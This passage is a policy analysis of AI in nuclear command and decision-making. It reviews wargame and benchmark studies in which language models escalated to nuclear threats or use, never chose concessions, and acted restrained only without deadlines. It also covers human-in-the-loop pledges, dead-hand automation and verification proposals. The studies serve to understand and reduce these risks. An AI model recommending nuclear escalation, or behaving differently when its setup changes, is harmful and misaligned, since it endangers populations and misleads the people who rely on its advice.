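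In the European Leadership Network's two tabletop exercises, younger participants tended to trust AI, but many participants preferred traditional systems for both early warning and data analysis. Saltini also reports that trust depended on whether the advice fitted what people already believed. A leader inclined to attack might welcome aggressive advice that a more cautious one would ignore. Two exercises can't establish how common these reactions are, but they suggest that a human decision-maker may not provide an independent check, because the AI might just give leaders another reason to do what they already wanted.

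Leaders may not know that AI has shaped the advice they receive. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its spread into neighbouring systems almost certain. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks and sensors feed into them. Suppose one model misidentifies a vehicle in a satellite image, another classifies the vehicle as a sign of launch preparations, and a third includes those preparations in a summary for the president. The president would see what looked like several pieces of evidence, all based on one mistake. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

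A good AI adviser could make war less likely. Participants in RAND's workshops agreed that the riskiest period would come just after AI gained a new capability, and that the system might eventually make fewer errors than people. Geist and Lohn consider sharing the adviser's algorithm with the adversary, which could ease fears and make miscalculation nearly impossible. But an adversary that knew exactly what would trigger escalation could provoke the state while staying just short of that point. A state that trusted its own predictions of escalation might also take risks that uncertainty would otherwise discourage.

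### How conventional forces could start a nuclear crisis

In its 2025 analysis, SIPRI argues that AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even when armed forces use it only in conventional operations. It bases this argument on existing research and military examples, not an experiment, and starts from the fact that nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. For example, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system launches missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

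A state might use AI to mount a cyberattack on a satellite system that supports its enemy's conventional and nuclear forces. Even if the attacker wanted only to weaken conventional operations, the enemy might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack, which would be inadvertent escalation.

Lin can imagine China's early-warning system mistaking an AI-driven launch of an SM-3, a US missile-defence interceptor, for an attack on satellites. The United States used a ship-launched SM-3 against a satellite in February 2008, after changing the software and adding instruments. Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, is now integrating AI into Aegis, the combat system that controls such launches.

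Software that advises commanders of conventional forces could also cause escalation. SIPRI notes that AI may be good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land but bad at inferring what an enemy intends, because nobody can observe intentions directly. A commander who misjudged the enemy's aims might unknowingly order a strike that crossed a nuclear threshold. SIPRI considers this kind of error more dangerous when a state keeps nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, as Russia and the United States do. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. Requiring several people to approve nuclear use would also provide more chances to catch a mistake.

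During its war with Russia, Ukraine has used conventionally armed, AI-enabled drones to strike parts of Russia's nuclear force, including strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, however, and it is unclear how much difference AI made to them.

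### What language models choose in simulated crises

Two studies from 2024 began using large language models to study what an AI adviser might recommend. Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran wargames among invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, simulated a conflict between the United States and China with no nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

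In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

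Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes short of all-out nuclear war, in 95% of games. Individual models crossed this threshold in 64% (GPT-5.2) to 86% (Claude) of their games. These figures may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because they include every choice at or above a certain escalation step, and some of the higher steps are threats of strategic attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and an expanded campaign of strikes in the other.

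The models never chose any of the eight options for accommodation or withdrawal, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when they were losing badly. At most, they reduced the violence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games and won none of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of its games. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline.

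The rules also favoured escalation. Territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would therefore usually have lost ground. The models were willing to make nuclear threats and use nuclear weapons under these rules, but no people played the same game, so the results don't show whether human players would have been more restrained.

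Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the threat that country faced. They put each prompt to each of eight American and Chinese models five times, with the possible answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

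In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of responses that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its responses. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

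The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that lets a model's answers vary, so a military could probably make its own system more consistent. That wouldn't necessarily make it safer, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

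Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of Payne's games but almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model had many chances to escalate in each game but only one in each benchmark question. Payne's game also had an opponent, a history and a way to win. Whether a model recommends using nuclear weapons therefore seems to depend heavily on how the task is set up, and neither figure can be used to predict what GPT-5.2 would tell a president.

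Real advice would also be more flexible than a choice from a list. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options. The models did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses, often to combine options or attach conditions. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. Neither study tested how a leader would respond to a model's recommendation, which is where automation bias would matter.

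In real crisis advice, the disagreement between runs may be the most worrying result. A leader who saw only one answer could not tell that the same question might have produced a different one. Staff who asked several times could pass on the answer they preferred. The exercises for Saltini's study suggest leaders would find that answer most convincing if it matched what they already believed.

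## Human control of nuclear weapons and proposals to secure it

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in differing terms, to keep a person in control of nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on any way to check that the others are keeping the promise. Such a promise may also mean little if AI advice can mislead the person who decides.

### In the loop, on the loop and in control

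*"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, by the American advocacy group Arms Control Association, distinguishes three arrangements. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it can act, so nothing is launched if the person does nothing. A system with a human on the loop chooses and attacks targets by itself unless a person intervenes to stop it. A fully automated system operates without any human involvement.

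Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard. Participants in Pugwash's Rome consultation in July 2026 thought it required decision-makers to understand the systems they use and be able to challenge their output. Decision-makers would also need independent assessments, and the time and authority to reject the AI's recommendations.

Not all governments accept the phrase "human in the loop". Russia opposes using it in international agreements because international law does not define it. The United States promises to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, but for conventional weapons it prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Su and colleagues, defenders of that wording think "in the loop" wrongly suggests that someone steers a weapon from launch to impact.

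The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, kept a person in the loop, but it is doubtful how much control that person had. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated the system, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working link to the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. The system may still be active in some form, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

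The official could refuse to launch, which would be crucial after a false alarm. But he would probably have had no superior to ask and little evidence beyond the sensor readings that had triggered the transfer of authority to him. Perimeter also took the decision away from political leaders. Britain promises "human political control" of its weapons at all times, and a system like Perimeter would break that promise even if a person made the launch decision.

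Suppose that a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning, and that AI has drafted four options, all of them strikes. The president approves the smallest. A human was in the loop, but the AI's options did not include waiting. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in the group's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that such menus could leave out creative solutions. Pugwash's participants thought that a person who approves a recommendation at the end of such a process might have only nominal control.

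The president has far more authority than the official in the bunker but might have less real choice, because the official knew he could decline to launch. A second list of options, prepared by staff who had not seen the first, would help, as would a rule that every list must include waiting.

### The case for a dead hand

A state might automate because it fears losing the ability to retaliate. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own to deter attacks on Washington. As Schwartz and Horowitz present their case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could destroy the American command system before a president could respond. If retaliation were automatic, an enemy would gain little by killing the leadership first.

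Some states do face this time pressure. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30–45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI.

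Very few scholars support automating nuclear use, however. The obvious objection is that a dead hand connected to the Soviet warning system in 1983 would have had nobody like Petrov to question the false alarm. Perimeter's sensors looked for actual explosions, which is safer than relying on a missile warning, but the faster weapons that worry Lowther and McGiffin create pressure to act on the warning alone. Speed also makes errors harder to stop. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could reverse a nuclear strike. Hackers might also trigger the system to start a war between their enemies, or disable it before an attack.

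A dead hand also protects only the order to retaliate, and the weapons still have to survive the attack. A country with missile submarines at sea can wait before retaliating, so it may benefit more from a reliable way for a successor to take command.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives further reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and they find it hard to validate AI for critical systems. Leaders usually want to keep control over escalation. In 2016, the head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew on board the B-21 bomber, then in development, especially because it would carry nuclear weapons.

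Horowitz mainly argues that the choice to automate depends on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability. A confident state gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while one that feels exposed may accept the risk. He therefore expects North Korea or even Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could stem from its sense of conventional military inferiority, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. He adds that autocrats may like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might turn against them.

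The argument is plausible, but Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. The Soviet Perimeter system fits the argument only if confidence means confidence that leaders as well as weapons would survive an attack, because the Soviet Union had a huge arsenal and still feared losing its leaders. If he is right, better tracking of mobile launchers and submarines would make a first strike more tempting for one side and automation more tempting for the other.

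Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest soon after a system is introduced, when people trust it more than they should and automation bias is strongest. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore software that could have caught a false alarm. Their expectations match what the system can do only once they have experience with it.

### An experiment on automated threats

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to test whether automation could also help an aggressor. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, provided the other driver sees it. Handing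 the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way.

British respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

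The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the public. Automation raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by 12.3 percentage points, and their estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. It also raised the share strongly opposed to NATO military action from 10.9% to 20%, although 42–47% still supported such action.

About 1,060 people took a second survey in February 2024. This time the text did not state outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

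In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions in random order. Their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, and did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down.

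Schwartz and Horowitz write in a later commentary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), that automated threats were more credible and made respondents readier to back down. That is a fair summary of the first survey, but the second clearly supports only the claim about credibility, and the politicians' answers support only the claim about backing down. The politicians' result is more worrying because politicians are closer to the decision, but it comes from a small sample and does not show the mechanism that the theory predicts.

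In the scenario, respondents also knew from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on. A real government would be less certain, and if its prime minister suspected a bluff, it is unclear how much of the effect would remain.

### What governments have promised

The table gives the main pledges recorded by the Arms Control Association as of July 2026. It lists none for Israel or North Korea.

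| State | Main statements | What people will control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper with Britain and France, 2022; national report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy and joint paper, 2022 | The weapons, politically, at all times; actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use |
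| France | Joint paper, 2022, noted again in its 2026 national report | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use |
| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "all relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement, with oversight by the top leadership |
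| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Endorsement of a summit document, 2024; comment to the United Nations | Decisions on use, and actions critical to informing and executing them |

The word "informing" makes the American, British and French pledges broader than the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who chose from a list of options written by AI would comply with that statement. The pledges also call for human control over drawing up the list, because that is part of informing the decision.

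It is unclear how far the broader wording restrains anyone. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret vast streams of data. Two months later, the Trump administration renewed the promise to keep a human in the loop. Both statements can be true if people check what the AI produces, but nobody outside the command can tell how thoroughly they check it.

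Russia's position also leaves room for change as AI improves. In December 2024 the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the technology had not been fully studied.

Attempts to widen the pledge have had mixed results. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, report that the United States put the wording of the 2022 joint paper into the February 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI, then removed it before the international launch that November. Officials from states without nuclear weapons had worried that a promise of human control might make a human decision to use them look legitimate. The wording returned in 2024 in a non-binding document from a summit on responsible military AI in South Korea. More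 than 60 countries endorsed the document, including four with nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

### Proposals and how to check them

Participants in RAND's 2017 workshops doubted that arms control could work for AI. In 2026, participants in Pugwash's consultation saw similar difficulties, because AI has many uses and private companies develop much of it. They therefore favoured several layers of rules for particular uses over a single treaty.

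SIPRI's recommendations have become more specific since 2020. Su and colleagues now propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they think no state yet has in working form. The ban might have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise evade it by calling a nuclear drone conventional. They also suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI and rules of conduct based on the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea. Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

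The European Leadership Network has proposed a moratorium on sensitive uses of AI. It is also working with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab on a project called *Firebreaks*, which the association describes as a future menu of specific options. Judging from Kimball's editorial, a firebreak might be an automated barrier in a command system that blocks AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

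Nobel laureates and other experts who met near Rome in July 2026 made the broadest demands. In the Rome Declaration, formally titled *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), they called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. They did not define "reckless" or explain how to verify compliance. They also asked nuclear states to move away from launch on warning and to conduct fail-safe reviews, in which a country checks its own forces for ways that someone could seize or manipulate them.

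Most of the proposers say little about verification, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

| Proposal | What states would have to do | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Keep a person in every launch decision | The vehicle, but not whether its software waits for approval |
| Moratorium on sensitive uses | Keep AI out of chosen parts of nuclear command | Almost nothing from outside |
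| Treaty on reckless integration | Agree on what is reckless, then give it up | Nothing until they define it |
| Fail-safe reviews | Look for weaknesses in their own forces | That a review took place, but probably not its findings |
| Technical controls, as discussed at Pugwash | Authenticate orders, add interlocks and restrict silent software updates | Little without access to secret systems |
| Hotlines and rules of conduct | Answer calls and follow agreed procedures | What the other side does in each incident |
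| Move away from launch on warning | Change alert levels and war plans | Some physical signs, such as warheads stored apart from missiles |

The measures that most directly protect human control of nuclear weapons are the hardest to verify. A software update could remove a command system's requirement for human approval. A state that opened its code to inspection would risk showing an enemy how to attack the system.

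Rules about behaviour and alert levels are easier to check, and they help even if nobody knows what AI a rival uses. A president with an hour to decide can question a list of options more thoroughly than one with ten minutes. But Pugwash's participants noted that AI-enabled surveillance could expose the forces it watches as well as support verification. Satellites good enough to confirm that launchers are off alert might also help an attacker find them.

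### Whether an uninspected pledge is worth having

Some experts cited by Su and colleagues say that without benchmarks and rules behind them, the present commitments are "little more than an illusion of safety." Pugwash's participants, by contrast, argued that the difficulty of verification should not delay agreement on core norms, starting with the principle that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

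Pugwash has the better case on that principle. A state that wanted to frighten its rivals with an automated launch system would have to tell them about it, as Putin does in the survey scenario. This would publicly break its pledge, and other governments could respond without inspections. A secret system built only to guarantee retaliation could escape notice, but it would lose much of its value as a deterrent.

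A pledge can also influence decisions within the state that makes it, because officers can cite it when they object to a design and legislators can tie funding to it. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to bar the use of federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Su and colleagues cite permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code, as a precedent for nuclear states cooperating on safety.

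The case is much weaker for AI that informs decisions. A state gains nothing by announcing that it has broken this part of the pledge, and it might not know that it has, because AI can enter the process through an intelligence summary or a contractor's software. Governments could make this part more credible by stating which functions they reserve for people, as Pugwash's call for transparency about AI's uses implies, and by giving leaders more time to decide. Rivals could at least look for signs that leaders have more time.
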